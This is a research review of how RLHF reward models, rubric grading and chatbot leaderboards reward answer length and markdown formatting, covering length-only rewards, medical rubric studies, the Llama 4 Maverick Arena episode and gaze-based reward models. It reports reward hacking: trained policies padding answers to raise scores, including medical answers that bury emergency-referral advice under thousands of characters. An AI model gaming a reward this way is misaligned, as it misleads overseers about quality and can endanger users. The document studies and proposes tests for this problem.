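Researchers had noticed years earlier that answers grow longer during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain this growth could explain. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (human preferences between long answers to questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-generated preferences about dialogue).

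On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If the policy had only learned to write longer answers, answers of a given length would earn the same reward as before, and all the improvement in reward would come from answers moving into longer bands.

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among answers of similar length, so length accounted for 98% of the gain. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the answers closer in length, and length accounted for about 85% of the gain. In the standard runs on the other datasets, it accounted for about 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close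 to the maximum length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

Under the length formula used for WebGPT, which has a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens gets 0.5. LLM judges preferred the policy trained with this formula to the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with a real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length formula and 63% for the real reward model.

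Another test suggests that the judges did not simply prefer longer answers. Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT prompt and always picked the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length, yet they won only 48% of comparisons with the starting model's ordinary answers. Training on length must have improved the answers in some other way. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length by writing more descriptively. A reward for presentation can therefore improve substance by accident, and some of the growth in length may have been useful.

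Changing the PPO setup did not stop answers from getting longer. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards and leaving out long answers. The answers were usually shorter than under standard PPO, but always longer than the starting model's. The reward was always lower than with standard PPO, and in some runs it did not improve at all.

The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little about WebGPT raters' preferences except that they chose longer answers. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell by only seven or eight points and stayed well above chance.

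### Rubrics can reward longer, worse answers

Scoring answers against a rubric that lists what they should contain does not necessarily solve this problem. Mahmoud et al. and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) both describe medical models whose rubric scores rose during training, while judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model. Both studies mainly examine length and how many of the rubric's points an answer includes, with much less on markup.

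Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using GPT-OSS-120B to grade its answers on each rubric item. They asked three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Since the judges were the same both times, the reversal came from whether they used the rubric.

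The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02 points.

The rubrics may explain this. Items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion items that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share for the other items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long. Some items reward formatting directly, but the study doesn't measure how much markup contributed.

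When a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked the rubric, the medical answers became 4.1 times as long, and their overall rating fell more than twice as far as it did with the stronger judge. Early in training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the rubric credit that the policy had newly earned. By the end, that share had risen to 65%.

The instructions for the comparison without the rubric favoured shorter answers. Judges had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This could explain some of the preference for the untrained model, but it explains the drop in factual correctness less convincingly. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

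*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats its main experiment three times with Qwen3-4B, another small open model. It measures coverage with the question-specific criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. It measures appropriateness with separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers kept these criteria out of training. An LLM judge applied both sets. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

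After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in the text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Presentation affects more than taste here, because a worried parent may stop reading before reaching the correct advice.

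Two judges who compared the medical answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a consistent verdict. The reversal did not extend to writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. On science questions the judges disagreed, with one preferring the trained model 99% of the time and the other preferring the untrained model 90% of the time.

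The researchers blame additive rubric rewards, which let a policy make up for missing the most important point by including many easier ones. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more item and still get a higher reward.

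Length and formatting explain less of the decline than one might expect. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. In another run, they tripled the weight of critical rubric items and set the weight of formatting items to zero. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Formatting items made up only 7.2% of the criteria, so there was little reward for formatting to remove.

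Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the rubric's items into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. If items worth 5, 3 and 2 points form one group, an answer that meets only the first two scores 0 instead of 0.8. An answer also loses a group's credit if it commits a failure listed for that group, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, and coverage also rose, to 35.0. But the untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness with answers less than a third as long. Credit for different groups still adds up, so writing more still increases the reward.

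The two studies disagree about the main cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that rarely penalize errors or bloat, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the item scores. The latter has better evidence, because grouping the same medical items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But missing penalties could account for much of the remaining two-thirds, so a developer who changed only how the scores are combined would probably still get answers that are too long.

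## Have released chatbots and public leaderboards been affected?

Presentation clearly affects public leaderboards. Correcting for formatting moves some well-known models by more than 20 places. In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with a model that the public could not download and that wrote long, heavily formatted answers. The effect on everyday chatbots is harder to establish, because developers also choose formats on purpose.

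### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as a model anyone could download. Simon Willison, in *llama 4*, quotes the launch announcement, in which Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version it released. Testers soon reported that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

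Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting at thezvi, an AI newsletter, complained that nearly all the answers opened by praising the user.

In a statement of 8 April, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena criticized Meta for not making clear that it had tuned the experimental version to appeal to human voters. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, but readers were not told that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimized for chat. Neither company said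 in these statements whether Meta customized the model through training, a system prompt or both.

The experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it, while the released version ranked 32nd on Arena as of 12 April. Style control therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between them. It corrected for length and markdown but not for emojis or flattery, and the experimental version may also have given better answers. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because neighbouring models often had very close scores, according to The Decoder.

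Many voters evidently liked the experimental version's answers, and its popularity lasted. In a worked example that uses votes released in July 2025 and no style control, LMArena ranks it ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clearest fault in the episode was that Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the public gets a different model, Arena removes the score until it can test that model. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores as "preliminary" if it collected the votes anonymously before release, and it keeps that label until enough new votes arrive.

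These rules address the mismatch in the Maverick case, but developers can still tune a model to win votes. They may test several anonymous variants before release, and Arena privately shares the results and conversation data with them. A developer can then release the variant that voters liked best. This is best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of single answers, so if the variants differ more in style than in quality, the choice will depend mostly on style. The new rules ensure that the public gets the winning variant, so any padding that helped it win will also be in the released model's answers.

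Arena also changed the ranking that visitors see first. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view since May 2025, the month after the Maverick episode. The search leaderboard became an exception that August. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so anyone can check how much it affects a model's position.

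### What happens when developers receive the votes

Companies rarely publish what they do with Arena votes, but Huang and colleagues recorded the whole process in an experiment in autumn 2026. Ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted as the developers. Each trained the same NVIDIA base model into a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base, scored 1,182 points, and the best of the agents' chatbots scored 1,161. With style control, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

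The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days for training. The median answer from the chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot's style-controlled rating had been 207 points below that of NVIDIA's chatbot, and the gap shrank to 35. With answers of similar style, it should now win about 45% of votes between the two, up from 23%.

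A median of 61 tokens is only two or three sentences, so many of the longer answers were probably more useful. The gain also remained after the correction for length, although a regression can't reliably separate style from substance when answers become eight times as long. The feedback made most of the models more popular, but their benchmark scores changed much less. Across the ten agents, the median model closed only two more percentage points of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot, and changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in ratings. However, the benchmarks may not measure some of what people want from a chat.

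### Which models rise and fall

Style corrections tend to lower the ranks of models that format heavily and raise those of plainer ones. The table lists some of the largest changes, including results from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs.

| Ranking and correction | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024: length and markdown | GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus, Llama-3.1-405B |
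| Arena, April 2025: emojis and tone added | Grok 3, experimental Maverick | Claude 3.7 |
| Compar:IA, 2026: formatting | Mistral Small 2603 (9th to 33rd), Mistral Large 2512 (3rd to 24th), gpt-oss-120b (37th to 56th) | GPT-5.3 (45th to 27th), o4-mini (76th to 63rd) |
| Compar:IA, 2026: formatting, length and language | gpt-oss-120b (48 places), Mistral Small 2603 (35), Mistral Large 2512 (33) | GPT-5.3 (43 places), Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (34), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (28) |

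Arena found in 2024 that the correction changed the ranking even among the best models. On hard prompts, the correction left Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with ChatGPT-4o for first place. Arena's 2025 analysis lists the models that moved but not how many places each one moved.

The French figures come from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. Correcting for formatting barely moved most models, and the ratings before and after the correction had a correlation of 0.985. But the exceptions included some of the best-known models. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses somewhat different data, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

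These newer votes suggest that markup matters more than Arena's published coefficients imply. In the French data, an answer one standard deviation ahead on bold type had 19% higher odds of winning, or a 54% chance if the two answers were otherwise equal. The chance was still about 53% after Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length, readability and vocabulary. Arena's 2024 and 2025 coefficients for bold type both imply a chance of less than 51%.

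Part of the difference may come from how the studies measure formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues use the difference in raw counts, which can register heavy formatting better than Arena's proportional measure. This can't fully explain the gap, because Huang and colleagues used Arena's measure and found a much larger effect for lists. An answer one unit ahead on this measure for lists had a 57% chance of winning in their first round of votes and 56% in the second. Bold type had a clear effect only in the first round, so these estimates are less stable than Arena's.

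### Models have recognizable markdown habits

A classifier can often tell which chatbot wrote an answer from its formatting alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They kept the markers for bold, italics, headers, lists and code blocks, and replaced all other text with "xxx". A classifier trained on what remained identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With the full text, accuracy was 97.1%.

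Claude used bold type and headers less often than the other four, and many of its answers had neither. Claude models also rose in the rankings under both of Arena's corrections and under the fuller French one, which fits this pattern.

Most of these habits seem to arise after a model's initial training on text. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test with four smaller chat models, the classifier was right 77.7% of the time. With base models from the same families, which had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, it was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

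Chat models could also have learned their formatting by copying the example conversations they are trained on, so that evidence doesn't show that they learned it by being rewarded for it. Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, and this made the models' writing much more alike without any reward for style. A classifier that used the full text could tell the two apart 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

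A developer can also tell a model how to format its answers. In the study, adding one sentence that asked for plain text got the models to drop their bold type and lists. Arena lets developers choose the system prompt for a model it tests, so the formatting that voters see may partly reflect the developer's instructions. A company might ask for headers because its customers skim long reports, or forbid them because its chatbot reads answers aloud.

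A fingerprint can show that a model has a house style, but not where the style came from. To establish reward hacking, researchers would have to show that training made the formatting heavier and raised the score without improving the answers. Zhang and colleagues could compare the same model before and after training, but outsiders usually see only the finished chatbot. The Maverick case is more informative than most because outsiders could compare two finished versions.

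### Should leaderboards reward style?

Critics worry that companies and investors treat a popularity score as a measure of ability. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people evaluate billions of dollars of investment partly on these scores. The Decoder thinks other developers probably optimize for the leaderboard too, and argues that the most useful test is how well a model does the tasks a user cares about.

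Lambert defends style in *Style and information*, a chapter of his book from Manning. He points out that new books can become bestsellers by retelling familiar stories, and he attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's earlier Llama 3 models to their more entertaining personality. He argues that if training makes a chatbot more fun to use, "that is delivered value".

Yet Lambert was also among Meta's harshest critics over Maverick. In *Llama 4*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he called the results "fake" and the failure to release the tested model "a major slight to Meta's community". These positions are consistent because, if an enjoyable style has real value, users lose something when a company advertises it and then releases a different model.

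Some of the voting data support Lambert. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to roast them. A correction for tone could penalize the model for giving those users what they wanted. In the French votes, bold type had the largest estimated effect on requests for advice and summaries, where it can guide a reader, and no clear effect on translations, where it has little use. But the researchers sorted the prompts with keyword rules that they had not validated.

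The effect of bold type in the French data looks more like a first impression. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had about a 54% chance of winning after a single exchange, but only 51% in longer conversations. Voters who read more may have relied less on looks. But users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may also have involved different kinds of people and questions.

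If the preference for formatting were pure bias, removing it should make a ranking agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven of these tests. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. On the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 before the correction and 0.703 after. Those 38 did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved so far on the live leaderboard.

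One reason may be that models with higher ratings tend to format more, with a correlation of 0.60. A correction that lowers the scores of heavy formatters therefore also lowers the scores of some strong models. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes an answer useful in conversation, so they can't show that the uncorrected ranking is better.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which seems right. The uncorrected ranking is the better guide to which answers people choose, and may be enough for someone who wants a pleasant chatbot. The corrected ranking shows how much a model's place depends on formatting. A buyer can't learn from either ranking whether a model will do their own work correctly.

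## Would rewarding human attention make the problem worse?

Rewarding a model directly for attention would probably make the problem worse, because people look at and click on things that stand out as well as things that are useful. So far, researchers who train reward models with eye-tracking data have mostly taken a less risky approach. They give the reward model estimates of how long people would look at each word, but still train it to predict which answer people chose.

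These researchers used eye tracking because a vote records only the final choice. An attention signal might also show which parts of an answer led to that choice. An attention signal is any measure of where or how long people look or interact, such as fixations, reading time, clicks or dwell time (how long someone stays on a page).

### Reading time as an extra clue

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which adds estimated reading times to a reward model's input. A separate predictor, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary prose, estimates how long a reader would look at each token of the prompt and the answer, so the method doesn't record the raters' eyes. A small neural network converts these estimates into the kind of numbers the reward model uses to represent text, and the reward model receives them along with the text.

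For each pair, the reward model is still trained to score the answer that people chose above the one they rejected, not to favour answers that hold their attention. If people tend to reject answers that take a long time to read, the model can learn to give those answers a lower reward.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the answer people had chosen. OASST1 is a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

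| Reward model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Each score for a model with gaze is the best of three or six versions, which slightly overstates the benefit, but every version beat the text-only model on average. The gains of 4 to 9 percentage points are harder to interpret because the text-only models were weak. On HelpSteer2 they did little better than guessing, and on RewardBench two of the three scored below 50%. The OASST1 test set has only 416 pairs, so Mistral's gain of 4.7 points amounts to about 20 pairs.

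It is also unclear how much the gains depend on human attention. The estimates come entirely from text the reward model already has, so they cannot add information about how the raters actually read. They may help by marking the words that carry the most content. One could test this by feeding word lengths or random numbers through the same extra network and seeing whether accuracy rises as much.

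### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, have since refined GazeReward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from the fact that people take in text on either side of the point they are looking at. In English, this region extends about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. GazeReward assigns all of a token's reading time to that token, whereas the new version shares it with the neighbours. Token $i$ receives a share of token $j$'s reading time in proportion to

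$$\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the sharing extends and can differ between left and right. The reward model learns both values during training. For Llama-3-8B they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those values, the token just to the left gets 46% as much as the token itself, and a token four places to the right still gets 51%.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sharing reading time between tokens raised accuracy on OASST1 from 68.4% to 74.7%. The 68.4% model already used gaze, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of adding gaze to text. With GazeReward's other way of combining gaze with text, the gain was only 1.6 points.

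A further test casts doubt on the idea that the model improved because it came closer to human vision. Lee and colleagues tried spreading the reading times equally to both sides, which is unlike human reading. Llama-3-8B still reached 74.2%, against 74.8% for the lopsided version, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They suggest that spreading the reading times smooths out noise in the predictions, which would explain why results also varied less from run to run.

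A more accurate reward model is not necessarily less biased. If raters choose some answers because they are long, a model that predicts those choices more accurately may also reproduce their preference for length more closely. Gaze inputs would reduce the problem only if they helped the model tell good long answers from padded ones, and overall accuracy cannot show whether they do.

### Gaze in policy training

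Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, went on to train policies. They tried two methods. In one, the policy trains on a reward model with gaze inputs, as in GazeReward. The other uses gaze to divide up the reward. An ordinary reward model gives one number for a whole answer, which tells the policy nothing about which words earned it. If the answer's reward is $R$ and the predicted reading time of token $i$ is $g_i$, then that token receives

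$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

In a three-token answer with a reward of 1 and reading times of 0, 1 and 2, the tokens would receive about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The shares always add up to the reward $R$, so holding a reader's attention longer does not increase an answer's total reward. If every reading time rose by the same amount, the shares would not change.

Both ways of using gaze sped up training. With a Llama model, PPO took 41 steps to converge with an ordinary reward, 28 with gaze inputs and 22 when gaze was used to divide up the reward. With a Mistral model, the figures were 53, 29 and 31. All three approaches reached about the same final scores.

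Those scores came from a reward model that the researchers had not used in training. It matched people's choices in 69% of test pairs, and it may well have the usual bias towards length and formatting. Similar scores therefore don't show that the policies wrote similar-looking answers, and Galliamov and colleagues report no measurements of length or markup. If the underlying reward favours bold type, faster training might teach the policy to use it sooner.

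The second method adapts an earlier one. According to Galliamov and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2024) divided the reward using the attention weights in a reward model's last layer. These weights control how much a language model draws on each token when it processes the others. They do not measure where people look. A reward divided this way follows what the reward model uses, which may or may not be what readers look at.

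### How people read chatbot answers

GazeReward's predictors were trained on data from people reading ordinary prose, not comparing chatbot answers. To fill that gap, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged answers from OASST1. All had at least a master's degree taught in English. Each person compared about 30 pairs, reading the two answers one after the other before choosing. The answers averaged 58 words.

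On average, readers never looked directly at about half of the words in an answer, and the share was large even in short answers. They probably still took in some of these words, since people can read a little to either side of where they look.

Chosen answers were longer than rejected ones, but readers spent slightly less time per word on them. The effect sizes are 3.37 for the number of words and −0.20 for reading time per word, measured in standard deviations of the difference. These two numbers are not comparable. The length effect was calculated from averages for the 24 readers, and averaging over 30 pairs removes most of the variation between pairs. The reading time effect was calculated from 326 individual pairs. If the pairs were independent, an effect of 3.37 on averages of 30 would correspond to roughly 3.37 ÷ √30, or 0.6, on individual pairs.

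Word length does not explain the lower reading time. Chosen answers contained longer words, and people spent more time on longer words, which should have raised the reading time. One possible explanation is that people skim more when an answer is longer.

The study is weak evidence that reading time reveals a reader's own preference, because its "chosen" labels come from rankings by the volunteers who built OASST1. The 24 readers' own choices matched those labels only 58% of the time, so the study shows how people read answers that others had preferred.

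Total reading time and reading time per word can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose readers spend 0.25 seconds per word on a chosen answer of 70 words and 0.28 seconds per word on a rejected answer of 50 words. The chosen answer gets more reading time in total (17.5 seconds against 14) but less per word.

Rewarding total reading time would therefore encourage longer answers. Rewarding more time per word would remove that incentive, but it would favour the rejected answer in this example and could encourage confusing text that readers have to reread. Rewarding less time per word could also be exploited, because a policy could lower the average by adding filler that readers skip.

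Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared the readers' gaze with the attention weights inside several language models. The two were correlated, but training on preferences did not strengthen the correlation. The original Llama 3.1 model generally matched the readers' gaze better than a reward model built from it.

### Can a gaze predictor detect bold type?

None of these results shows how formatting affects attention to chatbot answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not mention rendering markdown in the OASST-ETC experiment, and their screenshot of an answer shows plain sentences. If any answers contained markup, the readers probably saw the raw symbols.

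A more basic limitation is that the predictors receive text, not a picture of the page, so a bold word reaches them at most as a word between asterisks. One of GazeReward's two predictors was trained on 800 plain sentences that averaged about 16 tokens. They contain no examples of how people read bold phrases or bulleted lists, so the predictor could not have learned from them that emphasis draws the eye on a rendered page.

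Predicted reading times for different types of word fit this account. Galliamov and colleagues averaged the predictions over the prompts in OASST2, the successor to OASST1. Verbs scored 0.27 and nouns 0.23, while list markers scored 0.04 and other symbols 0.03. The predictor thus assigns very little reading time to the marker at the start of a list item, which may be right, but it cannot estimate whether putting words in a list makes people look at them more.

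Predicted gaze is also only a rough guide to how people read plain answers. In the OASST-ETC study, the difference in reading time between chosen and rejected answers was −0.20 standard deviations for real readers, but one of the GazeReward predictors estimated it at −0.12. For pairs on which all the readers agreed, the predicted difference was no longer statistically significant, although the real one was.

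Predictors like these are therefore unlikely to reward bold type for catching the eye. This protection is accidental and would disappear if developers used real eye tracking or trained a predictor on screenshots. Lee and colleagues list typography among the influences on attention that their model leaves out, so a more realistic predictor might well include it.

### Bold titles attract clicks

Search engines provide better evidence of what happens when attention becomes a target. They have long used clicks to evaluate and improve their rankings, and they often bold the query's words in result titles and summaries.

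In 2010, Yue, Patel and Roehrig tested whether this bolding affects clicks on Google. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) describes their A/B tests, which showed different users different bolding in titles and summaries. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* (White and Horvitz, 2013) reports that results with more bold words in their titles attracted extra clicks. The paper's abstract, on the website of the conference organizer IW3C2, attributes this to attractive summaries "inflating perceived relevance".

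Clicks also contain information about quality. *Evaluating Accuracy of Implicit Feedback in Web Search* (2007) tracked people's eyes on Google's results page and tested the effect of manipulating the ranking. According to White and Horvitz's summary of that work, clicks are informative but biased, and comparing clicks on different results gives a good picture of which ones people prefer. A ranking system that learns from clicks is therefore likely to pick up both relevance and attractiveness.

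White and Horvitz warn of a possible feedback loop in which an attractive result gets more clicks, the search engine moves it up, and its higher position brings still more clicks. Online training can increase a model's use of bold type in a similar way.

White and Horvitz's own study found signs of such a loop in searches about medical symptoms. People were more likely to click on results whose captions contained alarming terms such as "heart attack", wherever those results appeared on the page. Results with serious conditions in their captions also tended to rank near the top, and the captions often didn't match the pages behind them. White and Horvitz infer from this mismatch that the engine had promoted many of these results because of past clicks. This is plausible, but they studied existing rankings and didn't change how the engine learned. Also, alarming words attracted the clicks,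 not formatting.

Clicking on a search result also differs from voting on an answer, because people click before they have read the page and have little to go on except the title and summary. Someone comparing chatbot answers can read both in full, so bold type may matter less to them. Dwell time at least reflects what people do after they open something, but it rises with length, and a long dwell time can mean either interest or confusion.

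Huang and colleagues' experiment with AI agents as developers showed that user feedback can make a chatbot's answers much longer. But users gave that feedback by voting, which records their judgement rather than their attention, so the result does not show what rewarding reading time would do.

One study came closer to using gaze itself as the target. According to Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking signals to build preference data for DPO. Their task was to generate text with a particular sentiment, so the study gives no evidence about layout. *AlEYEgnment* (2025) used gaze data to train models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a task in which formatting hardly matters.

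### When an attention bonus favours presentation

A simple illustration shows when a reward for attention would make the problem worse. Suppose that a reward model scores an answer by its quality $q$ and its presentation $f$:

$$\text{reward} = q + bf$$

Here $b$ is the weight on presentation compared with quality. Suppose also that the attention an answer receives depends on the same two things:

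$$a = sf + tq$$

The number $s$ measures how much presentation attracts attention, and $t$ how much quality does. The illustration assumes that $t$ is not negative, so better answers never get less attention. If a developer adds a bonus for attention with a positive weight $\lambda$, the total becomes

$$q + bf + \lambda(sf + tq) = (1+\lambda t)\,q + (b+\lambda s)\,f$$

The weight on presentation compared with quality was $b$, and it is now

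$$\frac{b+\lambda s}{1+\lambda t}$$

This is larger than $b$ when $b + \lambda s$ is larger than $b + b\lambda t$. The $b$ on each side cancels, and so does $\lambda$, which leaves

$$s > bt$$

A bonus for human attention shifts the reward toward presentation if and only if presentation counts for more, relative to quality, in people's attention than in the original reward. A larger bonus shifts the balance further but doesn't change the direction.

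The table gives an example of each outcome, with invented numbers. In both examples, the original reward gives presentation half the weight of quality ($b = 0.5$), and the bonus has a weight of 0.5.

| | Layout attracts most of the attention | Quality attracts most of the attention |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of presentation on attention, $s$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Effect of quality on attention, $t$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
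| Threshold, $bt$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| New weight on quality | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| New weight on presentation | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Presentation compared with quality | 0.75, up from 0.5 | 0.39, down from 0.5 |

In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 answers, the first bonus would raise presentation's share of the reward gain from 20% to 36%, and the second would lower it to about 13%. A larger bonus would move the balance closer to its limit of $s/t$, which is 2 in the first case, where presentation would count twice as much as quality, and about 0.13 in the second.

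An attention bonus is riskiest when the original reward is least biased. If $b$ is zero, the threshold is also zero, so any effect of layout on attention gives presentation some weight in the reward. A developer who had removed a reward model's preference for bold type could bring it back by rewarding attention. But if a reward model is heavily biased towards presentation, an attention bonus could improve it, even if layout attracts much of that attention.

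The assumption about $t$ may fail for reading time, because people can slow down when an answer is confusing. If better answers get less reading time, the bonus reduces the weight on quality. Attention is also unlikely to increase linearly with formatting. A bold phrase stands out because the words around it are plain, so its effect should fade as a policy puts more of an answer in bold. That might limit how much bold type a reward for attention would produce. Length has no such limit if the reward depends on total reading time, at least until readers give up.

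### How to test it

Neither GazeReward nor its successors tested whether rewarding attention makes a chatbot format its answers more heavily. A test would first need to measure how an answer's layout and quality affect people's attention, then train policies with attention as the reward.

For the first stage, researchers could prepare four versions of the answer to each question: correct and plain, correct and formatted, flawed and plain, and flawed and formatted. They would show the rendered answers in an ordinary chat window and track readers' eye movements. Each reader would see only one version of any answer, to avoid familiarity effects. The difference in attention between formatted and plain versions would give $s$, and the difference between correct and flawed versions would give $t$. A separate group would compare the versions and vote, which would give $b$.

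Suppose voters prefer the formatted version to the plain one 60% of the time, and the correct version to the flawed one 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these preferences to reward gaps of 0.41 and 1.39, so $b$ is about 0.29. If formatting adds 2 seconds of reading time and correctness adds 3, then $s$ is 2 and $bt$ is about 0.88, so a reward for reading time would favour presentation. If formatting added only half a second, the same reward would favour quality.

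In the second stage, researchers would train copies of one base model with different rewards:

- votes alone;
- votes, with gaze as an extra input to the reward model;
- votes plus a bonus for attention, at several weights;
- votes plus a bonus of the same size, with the attention scores shuffled between answers.

Training produces too many new answers for people to read, so the bonus would have to come from a model that predicts human attention. This model would need to be trained on the first stage's recordings and given images of the rendered answers, since a text-only model could miss the visual effect being tested. Comparison with the shuffled scores would show how much of any change comes from adding a noisy bonus rather than from attention itself.

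The researchers would then count the words, headers, lists and bold phrases in each policy's answers. To find out whether the answers had improved, they would check the facts and test readers' understanding, without using votes or reading time. If the bonus increased formatting more than the shuffled scores did, and neither accuracy nor understanding improved, the policy would be hacking the reward for attention.

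## How can evaluation separate presentation from substance?

Evaluators can separate presentation from substance fairly well when they can check an answer without relying on how it looks, as with code or a maths problem. For other tasks, every available method removes some of the bias but may also remove some real value. Formatted answers can win more often for several reasons, and it is hard to tell which are responsible.

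Formatted answers may win comparisons more often for several reasons. One is confounding, in which a third factor causes both the formatting and the wins. A model that understands a question may write a better answer and also organize it better, so its formatted answers would win more often even if no rater cared about formatting. Another is mediation, in which formatting improves something else that raters value. Numbered steps, for example, can make a recipe easier to follow, and raters may prefer it for that reason. Raters may also simply like the look of a formatted answer, and only that preference is a bias.

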